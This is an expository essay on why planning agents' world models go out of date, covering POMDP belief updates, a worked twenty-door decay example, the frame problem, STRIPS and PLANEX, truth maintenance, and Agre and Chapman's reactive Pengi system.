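# Why a Planner Cannot Assume Its Information Is Up to Date: Resource-Bounded Agents and the Upkeep of World Models

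## What a planner needs to know and why its information goes out of date

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a warehouse robot, a program that books flights, or a person running errands. Many agents plan by working out what to do several steps ahead. To do this, they need a record of the current situation, such as where the robot is, which doors are open, or how many seats remain on the plane. The record can go out of date because the world keeps changing while the agent thinks and moves, and the agent can sense only a small part of the world at a time. Researchers in robotics, decision theory and philosophy have worked on this problem since the first robot planners appeared around 1970.

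Every real agent is resource-bounded, meaning that its time, memory, computing power and sensing are limited. It therefore has to plan partly from stored information, which may be out of date. An agent without these limits could observe everything at every moment and would need no stored record of the present.

A plan is a sequence of actions that should bring about a goal. A policy is more general than a plan because it gives an action for each situation the agent may face. An observation is what the agent's sensors report at one moment, and it is usually partial and sometimes wrong. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) opens with a robot in a large office building that has a correct map of the corridors but still has trouble finding its way. It sometimes overshoots a turn or mistakes a corridor for a corner, so it is unsure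 where it is on the map.

A world model is an agent's internal representation of the world. *Acting with Reasoning*, a section of the second edition of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook, defines it as a representation of the world's state at a particular time, of the world's dynamics, or of both. The dynamics model describes how things change and what actions do, for example that pushing a certain handle opens a certain door. The state estimate describes how things are now, for example that door 7 is open. If a colleague closes door 7 while the robot is elsewhere, the dynamics model is still as accurate as before, but the state estimate is now wrong, and nothing inside the robot records when it became wrong. This is an outside change, meaning one that the agent did not cause and may not have seen.

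An agent with a state estimate and a dynamics model can try to update the estimate without looking, by applying the model to its own last action. Navigators call this dead reckoning. Poole and Mackworth point out that if a robot's wheel slips or its diameter is slightly off, the small errors add up until the estimated position is useless. Outside changes are in one way harder to account for than wheel errors. Wheel errors grow only when the robot drives, so the robot can tell that its position has become less certain, but a door can open or close while the robot stands still, without giving it any such sign.

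### The assumptions of classical planning

A classical planning program takes as input descriptions of the starting state, the goal, and each available action. It searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal, and the sequence is guaranteed to work if certain assumptions hold. In *Planning Agents*, the philosopher John Pollock names two of them: the planner has all the relevant knowledge when it begins to plan, and nothing important happens except through the agent's own actions. Classical planners also assume that every action has exactly its predicted effects. STRIPS, the best known of the early planners, made all three assumptions.

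These assumptions make planning much easier. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) describes a similar set as an omniscience assumption, under which the agent knows the initial state with certainty and can perfectly predict the effects of its actions and what other events will occur. Such an agent can compute the outcome of any plan in advance, so it has no reason to observe anything, and a fixed list of steps works as well as a plan that includes checks. If the world changes only when the agent acts, its description of the initial state also stays accurate however long it spends planning.

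Pollock thinks the assumption about outside change follows from the assumption about knowledge, since the planner would not know about an event from outside. This is true of surprises, but a planner can know about some outside changes beforehand, such as a door that locks every evening at six. Boutilier and colleagues' version of the assumption allows for this by requiring only that the agent predict outside events correctly. A change therefore harms a planner only if the planner can neither predict nor see it.

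Everyone in the field knew the assumptions were unrealistic, and Pollock reports universal agreement that planners would eventually have to do without them. The assumptions remain in use because they make the search manageable, and students still start with them. The third edition of Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) devotes an early part to agents that know what is true and what their actions do, then drops those conditions in later parts. Its chapter *Deterministic Planning* lists the conditions, including a single agent, predictable actions, no outside events that change the environment, and full observability.

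Pollock also argues that false beliefs sometimes cause plans to fail, but incomplete beliefs do so much more often. For example, his plan to feed his cat by opening a can and putting down a bowl usually works, but not if the cat is chasing a mouse, is comatose, or has been frightened by the dishwasher, and one could add exceptions indefinitely. Pollock offers this as an observation about human planning and gives no count of failures. The distinction between false and incomplete beliefs is also less clear when information is stale. "Door 7 is open" was true when the robot recorded it, but became false because of an event about which the robot had no belief.

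### Belief states and the POMDP

An agent that gives up the classical assumptions can no longer treat one description of the world as fact. It can instead hold a belief state, which assigns a probability to each way the world might now be, given all that the agent has done and observed. Keeping only the most probable state would take less computation, but the agent would lose track of its own uncertainty. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of an office robot that might be almost certain it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. If it recorded only "fourth floor", it would have no reason to go and read a sign on the wall to find out which floor it is on.

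The standard mathematical setting for such an agent is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling and colleagues define it by six parts:

- S, the set of states the world can be in;
- A, the set of actions open to the agent;
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′;
- R(s, a), the immediate reward the agent can expect from action a in state s;
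- Ω, the set of observations the agent can make;
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′.

"Markov" refers to the condition that the present state and action settle the probabilities for the next state, so that earlier history adds nothing. The agent's aim is the largest expected total of reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. T is the dynamics model. The belief state, written b, is the state estimate, and b(s) is the probability it gives to state s. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule yields the new belief b′:

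b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The agent first predicts how probable each new state s′ is by adding up the probabilities of reaching s′ from each old state, weighted by how probable that old state was. It then corrects the prediction by multiplying it by the probability that the sensors would deliver the observation o in s′. Dividing by Pr(o | a, b), the overall probability of that observation, only makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

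Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look alike. A robot tries to move east or west, but with probability 0.1 it goes the opposite way. A move into an end wall leaves it where it is. The robot starts with probability one third on each of squares 1, 2 and 4. It tries to move east and does not see the goal. Prediction alone would put probability 0.067 on square 1, 0.3 on square 2, 0.333 on the goal and 0.3 on square 4. Not seeing the goal rules out square 3, and rescaling the rest gives 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 for squares 1, 2 and 4. After the robot tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, the probability of square 4 rises to 0.736, so it has become fairly sure of its position from two observations that only ruled out the goal.

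Only the robot moves in that corridor, but in Boutilier and colleagues' office robot example, mail arrives in the mailroom with probability 0.2 at each step, wherever the robot is. T can include such events along with the effects of the robot's own actions. The robot can check for mail only in the mailroom, with a sensor that detects waiting mail 92% of the time and reports mail in an empty box 5% of the time. Suppose the robot empties the box and checks it again five steps later. Just before the check, the predicted probability that mail is waiting has risen to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If the sensor reports no mail, the probability falls to 15%, and if it reports mail, the probability rises to 97%. Between checks, the robot's belief comes to depend more on how often mail usually arrives than on its last observation, and a new check provides evidence of whether mail is there now.

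A properly computed belief state also makes the old log of actions and observations unnecessary. Kaelbling and colleagues call it a sufficient statistic, meaning that no further detail about the past would improve the agent's estimate of the present. They can therefore split the agent into a state estimator, which updates the belief, and a policy, which maps beliefs to actions. The policy does not need a separate category for actions that gather information. Driving into a dead end brings information, as asking for directions does, but it takes more time.

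The POMDP drops the classical assumptions about the present state, outside change and the effects of actions. It instead requires what Kaelbling and colleagues call "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics", and the update also requires a correct model of the sensors' errors. If mail arrives twice as often as T specifies, the robot's probabilities will be precise but wrong.

The other difficulty is the number of possible states, which doubles with every yes-or-no feature. Twenty doors that can each be open or closed give 1,048,576 combinations, and an unrestricted belief state has a separate probability for each one.

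Complexity theory has terms for how severe such difficulties can be. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists expect that no such method exists. A problem is PSPACE-hard if every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and no time limit can be quickly translated into it, so every PSPACE-hard problem is also NP-hard. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however much time and memory it has. These terms all describe the worst case, and Mole (2025), in *Computational Complexity*, warns against reading too much into them. Mole's example is that certain questions about Tetris are hard in this sense, which reveals little about how hard it is to play well with the pieces that actually fall.

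### Twenty doors

A small example shows how quickly a state estimate goes out of date. A delivery robot works in a building with 20 doors. Each door switches between open and closed at random, independently of the others, once every 30 minutes on average. The robot can check one door a minute, and it checks them in a fixed rotation. Its sensor never errs and its dynamics model has the exact switching rate, so errors in its estimate come only from doors that switch between checks.

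Take a door that the robot checked t minutes ago. It is still as the robot last saw it if it has switched an even number of times since, zero included. At random switching with an average of t/30 switches in t minutes, the probability of an even number is

½(1 + e^(−2t/30)) = ½(1 + e^(−t/15))

| Minutes since the check | Chance that the door is still as last seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 97% |
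| 5 | 86% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 19 | 64% |
| 60 | 51% |

After an hour the old observation is worth hardly more than a coin toss.

Just after a check, the 20 entries in the robot's record are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 19 minutes old. The chance that an entry of age t is wrong is ½(1 − e^(−t/15)), and the expected number of wrong entries is the sum of these chances:

Σ ½(1 − e^(−t/15)) for t = 0 to 19 = ½(20 − 11.4) ≈ 4.3

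The 11.4 is the sum of the twenty terms e^(−t/15). The chance that the whole record is right is the product of the separate chances, since the doors are independent:

1 × 0.968 × 0.938 × 0.909 × … × 0.641 ≈ 0.007

So at its best moment in each minute, the record has about four errors on average and is free of errors about 0.7% of the time, or once in 150 checks. A classical planner that took the 20 entries as facts would nearly always start from a false description of the building. A robot with a belief state would do better because it would know how far to trust each entry, giving the oldest a 64% chance of being correct and the newest 100%. It still could not tell which entries were wrong.

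Whether the four errors matter depends on which doors the robot has to use. A delivery may pass through only three of them. If those are the three the robot checked most recently, the chance that all three entries are right is 1 × 0.968 × 0.938, or 91%. If they are the three it checked longest ago, the chance is 28% with the same record.

The robot could also give up the rotation and check only those three doors in turn. It would then have the 91% after every check. The other 17 entries would decay until they were no better than coin tosses, and the expected number of errors in the full record would rise from 4.3 to about 8.6. The world model would still be better for this delivery, because checking a door is useful only if the result could change what the robot does next. Poole and Mackworth make the general point in *Agents Modeling the World*, from the first edition of their textbook,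 that there is usually no best model of the world independent of what the agent will do with it.

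## How the first planners kept their models up to date, 1969 to 1984

The designers of the first robot planners had trouble with their world models even before they considered outside changes. They stored facts about the world as sentences in formal logic, and they needed a way to work out which sentences would still be true after the robot acted. Their solution became the basis of most planning programs for many years, but it gave those programs no way to register changes that the robot had not made.

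### The situation calculus and the frame problem

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, divided intelligence into two parts. The epistemological part is a representation of the world from which the solution to a problem follows, and the heuristic part is the mechanism that finds the solution and decides what to do. A robot has an epistemological problem if it cannot leave a room because its record lacks the position of the door, and a heuristic problem if the record contains everything it needs but the search for a plan takes too long. McCarthy and Hayes thought that most earlier research had gone into the heuristic part, and they devoted their paper to the epistemological part.

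Their notation is called the situation calculus. A situation is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody could write one down in full, so a program holds only some facts about it. A fluent is anything whose value depends on the situation. For example, at(Robot, R1, s) is true if the robot is in room R1 in situation s. The expression result(p, σ, s) stands for the situation that results when p carries out action σ in situation s. One can use this notation to describe the effects of an action, for example that if a person at a safe has a key that fits it, the safe is open in the situation that results from using the key.

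The difficulty appeared when McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove that a person could start a conversation by looking up a number in the telephone book and dialling it. Their premises included that the other person was at home and that the caller had a telephone. The conclusion did not follow, because nothing in the premises implied that these facts were still true after the caller had looked up the number. McCarthy and Hayes had to add premises stating that looking up a number does not change these facts, which they called "quite ad hoc".

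The same thing happens with the delivery robot and its doors. An axiom for the action of going to a place y might be:

at(Robot, y, result(Robot, go(y), s))

This puts the robot at y, but nothing follows from it about any door. To keep its knowledge of the doors, the program needs two more axioms for every door d:

open(d, s) → open(d, result(Robot, go(y), s))

¬open(d, s) → ¬open(d, result(Robot, go(y), s))

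The planner needs similar axioms for the mail, the boxes and the lights, and then another set for the next action. McCarthy and Hayes estimated that n actions and m fluents might require mn such conditions, so ten actions and thirty fluents could require 300, nearly all of them stating that an action leaves a fluent unchanged. The frame problem is how to represent what an action leaves unchanged without listing it all.

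The door axioms also have a fault that a shorter notation would not fix. They are meant to record that driving does not move doors, but they imply that a door that was open when the robot set out is still open when it arrives. This is false if a colleague closes the door in the meantime. Likewise, the person being telephoned might leave home while the caller looks up the number. The calculus gives each action a single resulting situation, so "the action does not change this" and "this does not change" become the same statement. McCarthy and Hayes did assume that a complete situation determines everything that happens later, including the colleague's behaviour, but no program has a complete situation to work from.

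They proposed two ways to avoid the long list. One was to state only what each action changes and presume that everything else stays the same. The other was to reason about what normally happens. A program could conclude that a call would probably get through unless it had stored a sentence stating that the telephone system was out of order. This was meant to handle exceptions such as a torn-out page in the telephone book, which are as hard to list in full as the exceptions to Pollock's plan for feeding his cat. But the program relies on its own record, so if the telephone system is broken and nobody has reported it, the program will still conclude that the call would probably get through.

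McCarthy and Hayes also considered attaching a probability to every sentence, but objected that the information needed to choose those probabilities is not ordinarily available. The designer of a POMDP has to supply such probabilities.

### STRIPS

Cordell Green, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), built a planner that used the situation calculus and an automatic theorem prover. Fikes and Nilsson (1971) wrote in *STRIPS* that the frame problem kept it from solving any but trivial problems. Their own program, also called STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), assumes that whatever an action's description does not mention stays the same. Each description has a precondition that must be true before the action, a delete list of facts to remove from the model afterwards, and an add list of facts to put in. Each action needs only one description, however many facts the model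 holds.

A two-step task from Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, shows how this works. The robot is in room R1 and a box, BOX1, is in the adjacent room R2. Door D1 connects R1 with R2, and door D2 connects R2 with a third room, R3. The goal is to have a box in R1. The robot has two actions:

| Action | Precondition | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
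| GOTHRU: go through door d from room r1 to room r2 | robot in r1; d connects r1 and r2 | robot's old room | robot in r2 |
| PUSHTHRU: push object b through door d from r1 to r2 | robot and b in r1; d connects r1 and r2 | old rooms of robot and b | robot and b in r2 |

STRIPS first tries to prove the goal from the starting model, M0, and fails because the only box is in R2. It then looks for an action whose add list would let the proof continue, and finds that pushing BOX1 into R1 would do so. The precondition of that action becomes a new goal. It fails too, since the robot is not in the room with the box, but GOTHRU can put the robot there, and M0 satisfies the precondition of GOTHRU. STRIPS now applies the two actions to its model in order:

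| Fact | M0 | M1, after GOTHRU | M2, after PUSHTHRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's room | R1 | R2 | R1 |
| BOX1's room | R2 | R2 | R1 |
| Rooms that D1 connects | R1, R2 | R1, R2 | R1, R2 |

The goal is true in M2, so the plan is complete. The robot has not moved yet, so M1 and M2 are predictions. M1 has BOX1 in R2 only because M0 did and GOTHRU does not delete that fact. If somebody carries the box to R3 while STRIPS is planning, all three models stay the same, because the lists cover only the changes the robot makes.

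In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) distinguish two assumptions. The first, which they call the STRIPS assumption, is that an action affects only the facts on its lists. The second is the classical assumption that nothing changes except through the planned actions. In 1971 they had reasons to accept both. Most facts in Shakey's model were about walls, rooms and doors, and they expected changes only in the facts about the robot and the objects it handled. They therefore saved memory by storing each new model as a short list of differences from the first.

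The lists can also leave out an effect of the robot's own actions. Pollock points out that the person who writes the lists has to do the reasoning about consequences that the program cannot do, and that the right list depends on the problem. For example, feeding a cat makes it slightly heavier, but this belongs on the add list only if the extra weight matters, as when the cat is sitting on a board that will break under a little more weight. A missing entry like this leaves an outdated fact in the model even when the robot is alone in the building.

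Planning took long enough for outside changes to matter. In 1972, Fikes and colleagues tested STRIPS in an environment of seven rooms, eight doors and several boxes. One task was to push three boxes together, starting from an adjacent room. Planning this took STRIPS 14 minutes in all without stored earlier plans, and under five minutes when it reused parts of them. In the building with 20 doors, an entry that was correct at the start of 14 minutes of planning would have a 70% chance of being correct at the end.

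STRIPS also gave up plans that depend on observation, which the situation calculus had allowed. One of McCarthy and Hayes's examples is a strategy of walking 17 blocks south, turning right, and walking on until a street sign reads "Chestnut Street". The walker has to observe the sign, and the next action depends on the result. A STRIPS plan is a fixed list of actions with no such step. In *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) themselves described the preceding years' research as concerned with "simple" plans, meaning linear sequences by which one robot achieves one goal in a static environment.

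### Triangle tables and what they monitor

STRIPS planned for a real robot, a cart about the size of a small refrigerator with touch sensors, a range-finder and a television camera. The camera shook so much when the cart moved that the researchers named the robot Shakey. SRI worked on it from 1966 to 1972, according to Nilsson's 1984 report *Shakey the Robot*. Shakey's actions often did not have the predicted results, so it needed a program called PLANEX to supervise them.

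PLANEX supervises a plan by checking the set of facts on which the rest of the plan depends, called a kernel. Comparing the whole model with the planner's prediction after every step would almost always reveal differences, most of which would not matter. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, computes the kernels backwards from the goal. The last kernel contains the facts that prove the goal. Each earlier kernel contains the facts that the next action needs, together with any facts in the following kernel that this action will not supply.

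A triangle table stores all the kernels of a plan at once. Each row contains what one action needs, and each column shows where those facts come from. For the box-fetching plan, leaving out facts that nothing later depends on, it looks like this:

| Row | From the starting model | Added by GOTHRU | Added by PUSHTHRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Needed by GOTHRU | robot in R1; D1 connects R1 and R2 | | |
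| 2. Needed by PUSHTHRU | BOX1 in R2; D1 connects R1 and R2 | robot in R2 | |
| 3. Needed for the goal | BOX1 is a box | | BOX1 in R1 |

Kernel 1 is the whole first column of facts, from "robot in R1" down to "BOX1 is a box". Kernel 2 consists of rows 2 and 3 without the last column: BOX1 and the robot are both in R2, D1 connects the rooms, and BOX1 is a box. Kernel 3 is row 3, which concerns only the box and its room. It omits the robot's final room because the goal does not mention the robot.

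After each action PLANEX looks for a kernel that it can prove from the current model, starting with the last and working backwards. It then carries out the action that follows that kernel. Suppose that the robot has just tried one of its two actions:

| What the model now contains | Latest true kernel | What PLANEX does |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in R2, BOX1 in R2 | 2 | pushes the box through D1 |
| Robot in R1, BOX1 in R2 | 1 | goes through D1, again if necessary |
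| BOX1 in R1 | 3 | stops, since the goal is achieved |
| Robot in R2, BOX1 in R3 | none | calls STRIPS for a new plan |

The same search therefore repeats a step that failed and skips a step that has become unnecessary. PLANEX can also choose new objects or routes for a step, because its version of the plan has variables in place of many of the particular rooms and doors. Fikes and colleagues give the example of a robot that finds the door to its target room locked and reaches the room by another route. In *Triangle Tables* (1985), Nilsson proposed the tables as the basis of a programming language for robots.

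PLANEX does not monitor facts outside the kernels. This saves a great deal of work and is usually right, since most changes, such as a light going out in R3, have no bearing on the box. But it also means PLANEX detects a new opportunity only if it happens to complete part of the existing plan. If a second box appeared next to the robot, or if someone opened a door on a shorter route, the old kernels would stay true and the robot would carry on as before. Fikes and Nilsson acknowledge in their retrospective that a new plan from the actual state might be more efficient, but they kept the old plan because they assumed that replanning took a lot of computation.

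A more serious limitation was that PLANEX tested the kernels against the model, so when it found "BOX1 in R2" true, it had only found that sentence in its own record, possibly an old one. As Fikes and Nilsson also note, the monitor accepted whatever the sensors reported after each action, without allowing for errors. When it could not settle whether a condition was true, it did not seek more data. A condition that Shakey could not sense, such as whether a box was too heavy to push, could enter the model only by assumption or after a failed attempt.

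Fikes and colleagues remark that many execution problems would disappear if the system made a whole new plan after every step, but they ruled this out because it would take too much computation. Replanning would have helped the system use opportunities that were recorded in its model but that it had missed. It would not have corrected the model itself, so a planner with outdated facts would have used them again in each new plan.

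### Truth maintenance

One wrong fact can support many others. STRIPS might derive that two boxes are next to each other from their separate positions, and this conclusion must be removed when one of the boxes moves. In 1971, Fikes and Nilsson handled this by storing every derived fact with the basic facts it depended on. Before using a derived fact, the program checked that those basic facts were still in the model.

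Truth maintenance is a general form of this bookkeeping, and Jon Doyle's 1979 system is the best-known early example. The system records the reasons for each belief, which may include the absence of another belief. For example, it can assume that a door is unlocked unless it holds a belief that the door is locked. When a belief loses its last good reason, the system withdraws it and anything that depended on it alone. When two beliefs contradict each other, the system traces both to their underlying assumptions and withdraws one of those assumptions.

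Suppose the delivery robot believes that door 7 is open, that the route through it is therefore clear, and that a delivery will therefore take four minutes. If it sees the door closed, truth maintenance removes all three beliefs at once, so a single observation can correct a large part of the model. If the robot does not look, the three beliefs remain consistent with one another but may all be false. Truth maintenance runs only when a belief is added to or removed from the record, so a door closing unseen does not trigger it.

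Contradictions are also harder to interpret in a changing world. If the planner's record puts BOX1 in R2 and a new observation puts it in R3, they cannot both be true now, but the record may have been correct when it was made. To decide which to keep, the planner needs to know when each observation was made and roughly how often boxes move, and it cannot learn either by checking for logical consistency.

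### Interleaved planning and learning from failure

In interleaved planning, a program alternates between planning and acting, so it can replan in response to what happens during execution. PLANEX did this in a limited way. When no kernel was true, it gave STRIPS each kernel as a possible goal, so that a short new plan might return the robot to some point on the old one. Richard Alterman, in *Execution-time Response* (in Hammond, Agre and colleagues, 1990), judged that the early models had separated planning from acting almost entirely and had generally failed to provide for contingencies.

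Pollock argues that an agent should also interleave finding things out with planning and acting. A person can plan to fly to Los Angeles without knowing the flight schedule, and look it up when it is time to buy a ticket. Delaying the lookup leaves less time for the information to go out of date before the traveller uses it. But it does not ensure that an agent looks at the right moment, and most of Shakey's corrections to its model followed an action that had gone wrong.

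In a 1971 paper, Fikes traces an example by hand. The robot is to push boxes B1, B2 and B3 together, but its model has three errors. It places B1 elsewhere when B1 is already next to B2, it omits box B5, which is in the room, and it shows door D1 as open when it is closed. STRIPS makes a six-step plan that begins with going to B1. On the way, the robot bumps into B5, backs off, takes a picture and adds the box to its model. It tries again, reaches the place where B1 should be, touches nothing, and takes another picture, which shows where B1 is. PLANEX can now skip the step of pushing B1 to B2. The robot then goes to D1, finds it closed, and needs a new plan that takes it through a third room.

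If every later step succeeds, the robot carries out nine actions. It would have needed only six with a correct model at the start, so each of the three errors led to one failed action and time spent making another plan. Both trips towards B1 were unnecessary, because B1 was already where it should be. These failures did little harm, since a slow cart can bump into a box and back away. But a robot that drives over the edge of a staircase because its model still shows the stairs as blocked off may be too damaged to replan.

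Even harmless failures can make a plan worse than its alternatives. Suppose the delivery robot in the building with 20 doors saw door 7 open ten minutes ago. The route through door 7 takes four minutes, and the robot reaches the door after three. Another route takes six minutes and has no doors. If door 7 is closed, the robot has to come back and take the other route, for a total of 12 minutes. When it reaches the door, its observation will be 13 minutes old, with a 71% chance of still being correct. The expected time through door 7 is therefore 0.71 × 4 + 0.29 × 12, or about 6.3 minutes. A planner that treats the old observation as a fact expects the trip to take four minutes and chooses door 7, although the six-minute route is faster on average.

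Learning by failure also corrects only the errors that cause plans to fail. If the model lists a closed door as open, a plan may try to use the door, fail, and reveal the error. But suppose Fikes's robot found D1 closed and someone opened it a minute later. Unless the robot happened to observe the change, it would keep taking the detour through the third room, and no failure on those trips would lead it to check D1 again.

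## The case against an internal copy of the world, 1985 to 1993

In the mid-1980s a few researchers, several of them at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, stopped trying to improve planners' records of the world and began to ask how much of a record an agent needs. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, dates the change to 1985, when he and several others independently concluded that an agent can act sensibly without making plans. They then built programs and robots that stored very little about their surroundings. Such agents have very little information that can go out of date, so if the approach worked in general, the upkeep of world models would hardly matter.

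### What a world model takes for granted

Philip Agre, a fellow student of Chapman's, made the argument about knowledge. *Writing and Representation* (Agre, 1988) defines a world model as a component of a computer system whose internal structure corresponds systematically and objectively to states of affairs in the world. A process maintains the model as the world changes, and the system reasons by inspecting and manipulating the model. Agre thought his field had inherited this picture from philosophy without examining it, and his objections concern four assumptions behind it.

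The basic assumption is that knowing about the world means having a copy of it in one's head. Agre called this copy an orbiculus, or "little world". The name plays on the homunculus, the little person who seems, in some theories of perception, to sit inside the head and look at images. Philosophers had argued about the homunculus for centuries, and Agre wanted them to ask about the place where it was supposed to live.

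If knowledge is a copy of the world, a more complete copy is better knowledge. Agre found this standard in computer vision research, which often aimed to reconstruct the whole scene from an image. By this standard, the delivery robot should check all 20 doors in rotation, even though checking only the three on its route serves its delivery better.

A third assumption is that a separate process will keep the copy current. Agre's definition mentions this process only briefly, and many designs gave it little more attention. In STRIPS, the add and delete lists updated the copy to reflect the robot's own actions, but no part of the program updated it to reflect anyone else's.

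Designers also assumed that a symbol such as BOX1 refers to the right box without any effort by the agent. Agre thought making that connection was most of the agent's work. He once drove to a friend's house with printed directions to take a certain road and park near a white Honda outside the first house on the left. He took the wrong branch of a fork, came to a house on the left with a white Honda outside, and parked. He then searched for a long time because the car made him unwilling to doubt his earlier turn. He had matched correct directions to the wrong road and the wrong car.

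Another of Agre's examples is closer to the problem of outdated information. After a change in his office, he kept going to the wrong drawer of his file cabinet. He suspected that he was silently giving himself the same instruction as before, and that its wording still led him to the old drawer instead of the right one. If he was right, the instruction had become outdated even though its wording had stayed the same.

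The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had made a related objection in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He attributed to AI researchers an "epistemological assumption" that formal rules can capture everything people know how to do, whether or not people follow them. Dreyfus replied that a rule has to be applied to a situation, and that people use the situation's context to recognise what is relevant. If further rules pick out the context, they have to be applied too, and the regress has no obvious end. His target was broader than Agre's, since a robot could have rules for acting without a copy of the world.

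Agre also described a dilemma in which the designer of a world model must either make very restrictive assumptions or accept computations that are too long to finish. For example, a full belief state for the 20 doors needs about a million probabilities. Assuming that the doors are independent reduces this to 20, but the assumption is false in a building where a caretaker closes a whole corridor at once. The dilemma is less severe for smaller models. Three doors have only eight combinations, which a robot can handle without assuming independence.

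As evidence that people do not keep complete copies of the world in their heads, Agre described his experience with derailleurs, the mechanisms that move a bicycle chain between gears. He had taken several apart and put them back together, but with only a notebook in front of him, he could not work out how a derailleur changes gears or even list its parts. Defenders of inner models told him that perhaps the model decays, or that the head has too little capacity for it. Agre called this a lame excuse, because they offered it only when the evidence went against their theory. His complaint is fair against a theory that starts by assuming unlimited copies, but a theory of resource-bounded agents assumes limited memory from the start and would predict roughly what Agre reports, that he had kept "the rough idea".

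### Plans as programs and plans as communication

A planner's model of the world is useful only through the plans made from it. In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) call the usual view of plans "plan-as-program". A clever planner writes the plan, and a simple program called an executive carries it out mechanically, using only the knowledge in the plan. When something goes wrong, the executive hands control back to the planner. Agre and Chapman had four objections to this view.

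One objection was that if plans are programs, planning is automatic programming, which is undecidable in general. Chapman had proved similar results about planning in 1987, and they get worse as the descriptions of actions become more realistic. This objection would hold even if the planner's information were up to date.

Agre and Chapman also objected that the world changes unpredictably. Suppose someone is about to walk through the kitchen door to fetch a pen. A closed door would be a contingency, and a pen on a desk just outside the kitchen would be an opportunity. A plan can include a check for the door, but almost anything might be an opportunity, and the planner cannot list them all. They compared interleaved planning to driving a car and changing direction only after hitting something. The comparison is a little unfair to PLANEX, which looked for the right place in its plan after every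 action, though Shakey's plan in Fikes's example did run into box B5 in this way.

The third objection was that a simple executive needs everything spelled out, so the planner has to settle many details in advance that the executive could settle better by looking. Designers tried to hide the details in a library of ready-made subplans, but each subplan has to work in all circumstances, which makes it very difficult to write. Details settled early can also go out of date before the agent uses them.

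Finally, the executive has to connect the words of the plan with actual objects. To carry out PUT-ON(A, B), it must find out which object is A. This would be easy if every object had a bar code, but people often have to work to identify their own suitcase at an airport or their car in a car park.

Agre and Chapman proposed treating a plan as a communication, like instructions in ordinary language. The person using it knows roughly what they are doing, and the plan is one of several resources for deciding what to do next. To test the idea, they gave three people who did not know the area one-sentence directions from Agre's flat in Boston to a subway station about three blocks away. All three found it. The sentence left out a detour around a fence, a parking lot, and the fact that one of the streets it named had no sign at that corner. It could refer to "the hill" because a person standing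 at that corner can see only one.

A plan like this goes out of date slowly because it contains little information. A moved fence or a pile of rubbish on the pavement would not make the sentence false. But the plan still depends on some stored facts, since it assumes that the streets run where they did when Agre wrote it. Three successful walks in one neighbourhood are also weak evidence for a theory of all plans.

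In Agre and Chapman's videotapes of people playing arcade games together, one player told another not to go below an imaginary line on the screen, because monsters would then come round a corner and attack. Later this plan expired without anyone cancelling it. Both players went below the line because they could see that it was time to fight those monsters. A mechanical executive would have kept following the instruction until the planner withdrew it.

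### Pengi

Stories about derailleurs were unlikely to persuade AI researchers to give up world models. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, Agre (1997) recalled that the field judged ideas by the working systems that came out of them. Agre and Chapman's system was Pengi, a program that plays Pengo, a video game in which bees chase a penguin around a board of ice cubes. The penguin can kill a bee by kicking an ice cube into it, and a kicked cube slides in a straight line until something stops it.

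Pengi has a visual system, a simple motor system, and a central system that chooses actions. The central system is made entirely of combinational logic, meaning circuits whose output depends only on their present input. The visual system can place a few markers on things in the image, such as a particular bee or cube, and report on what is there. The markers keep their positions from one moment to the next, so Pengi has some memory, and Chapman objected when people called it purely reactive.

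The markers are the basis of what Agre and Chapman call deictic representation. Conventional planners give each object a permanent name, such as BEE-34, and store facts under that name. In his doctoral thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, Agre (1988) instead identifies things by their relation to the agent and their role in what the agent is doing. Pengi's entity the-bee-I-am-chasing can be a different bee at different times. If two bees change places, a planner that tracks BEE-34 and BEE-35 has to work out which is which, while Pengi only has to see whether there is a bee where it is aiming.

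Agre and Chapman illustrate this with a situation in which no cube is in line with the bee. The penguin can kick one cube so that it slides into a second cube and stops, which puts the first cube in line with the bee, and then kick the first cube again. A planner would produce four steps: go to the left side of the cube, kick it, go to the top of the cube, kick it again. The executive would then have to keep checking a long list of conditions, because the bee might wander off or another bee might disturb the cubes. Pengi makes no such plan. At each moment it chooses according to what it can see:

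| What is on the screen | What Pengi does |
|---|---|
| A cube next to the penguin is in line with a bee, with no other cube between them | kicks the cube |
| A cube in line with a bee is near the penguin but not next to it | moves towards the cube |
| No cube is in line, but a second cube could stop the first one in the right place | goes to the first cube to kick it |

If the bee stays still, Pengi makes the same four moves as the planner. If the bee moves after the first kick, Pengi has no plan to abandon and selects a different move. PLANEX similarly searched its kernels for the latest step that fitted the current facts, but it took those facts from its stored model, whereas Pengi gets them from the screen.

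Deciding afresh at every moment would be slow if each decision required long reasoning. Agre's thesis relies on his claim that everyday life is almost wholly routine, so consecutive decisions have mostly the same reasons. A program can store the reasons for each new conclusion and later rework only what has changed, much as truth maintenance does. Agre also describes the everyday world as "fundamentally benign". This matters because an agent that improvises will discover some things late, which is acceptable only if late discoveries seldom do serious harm.

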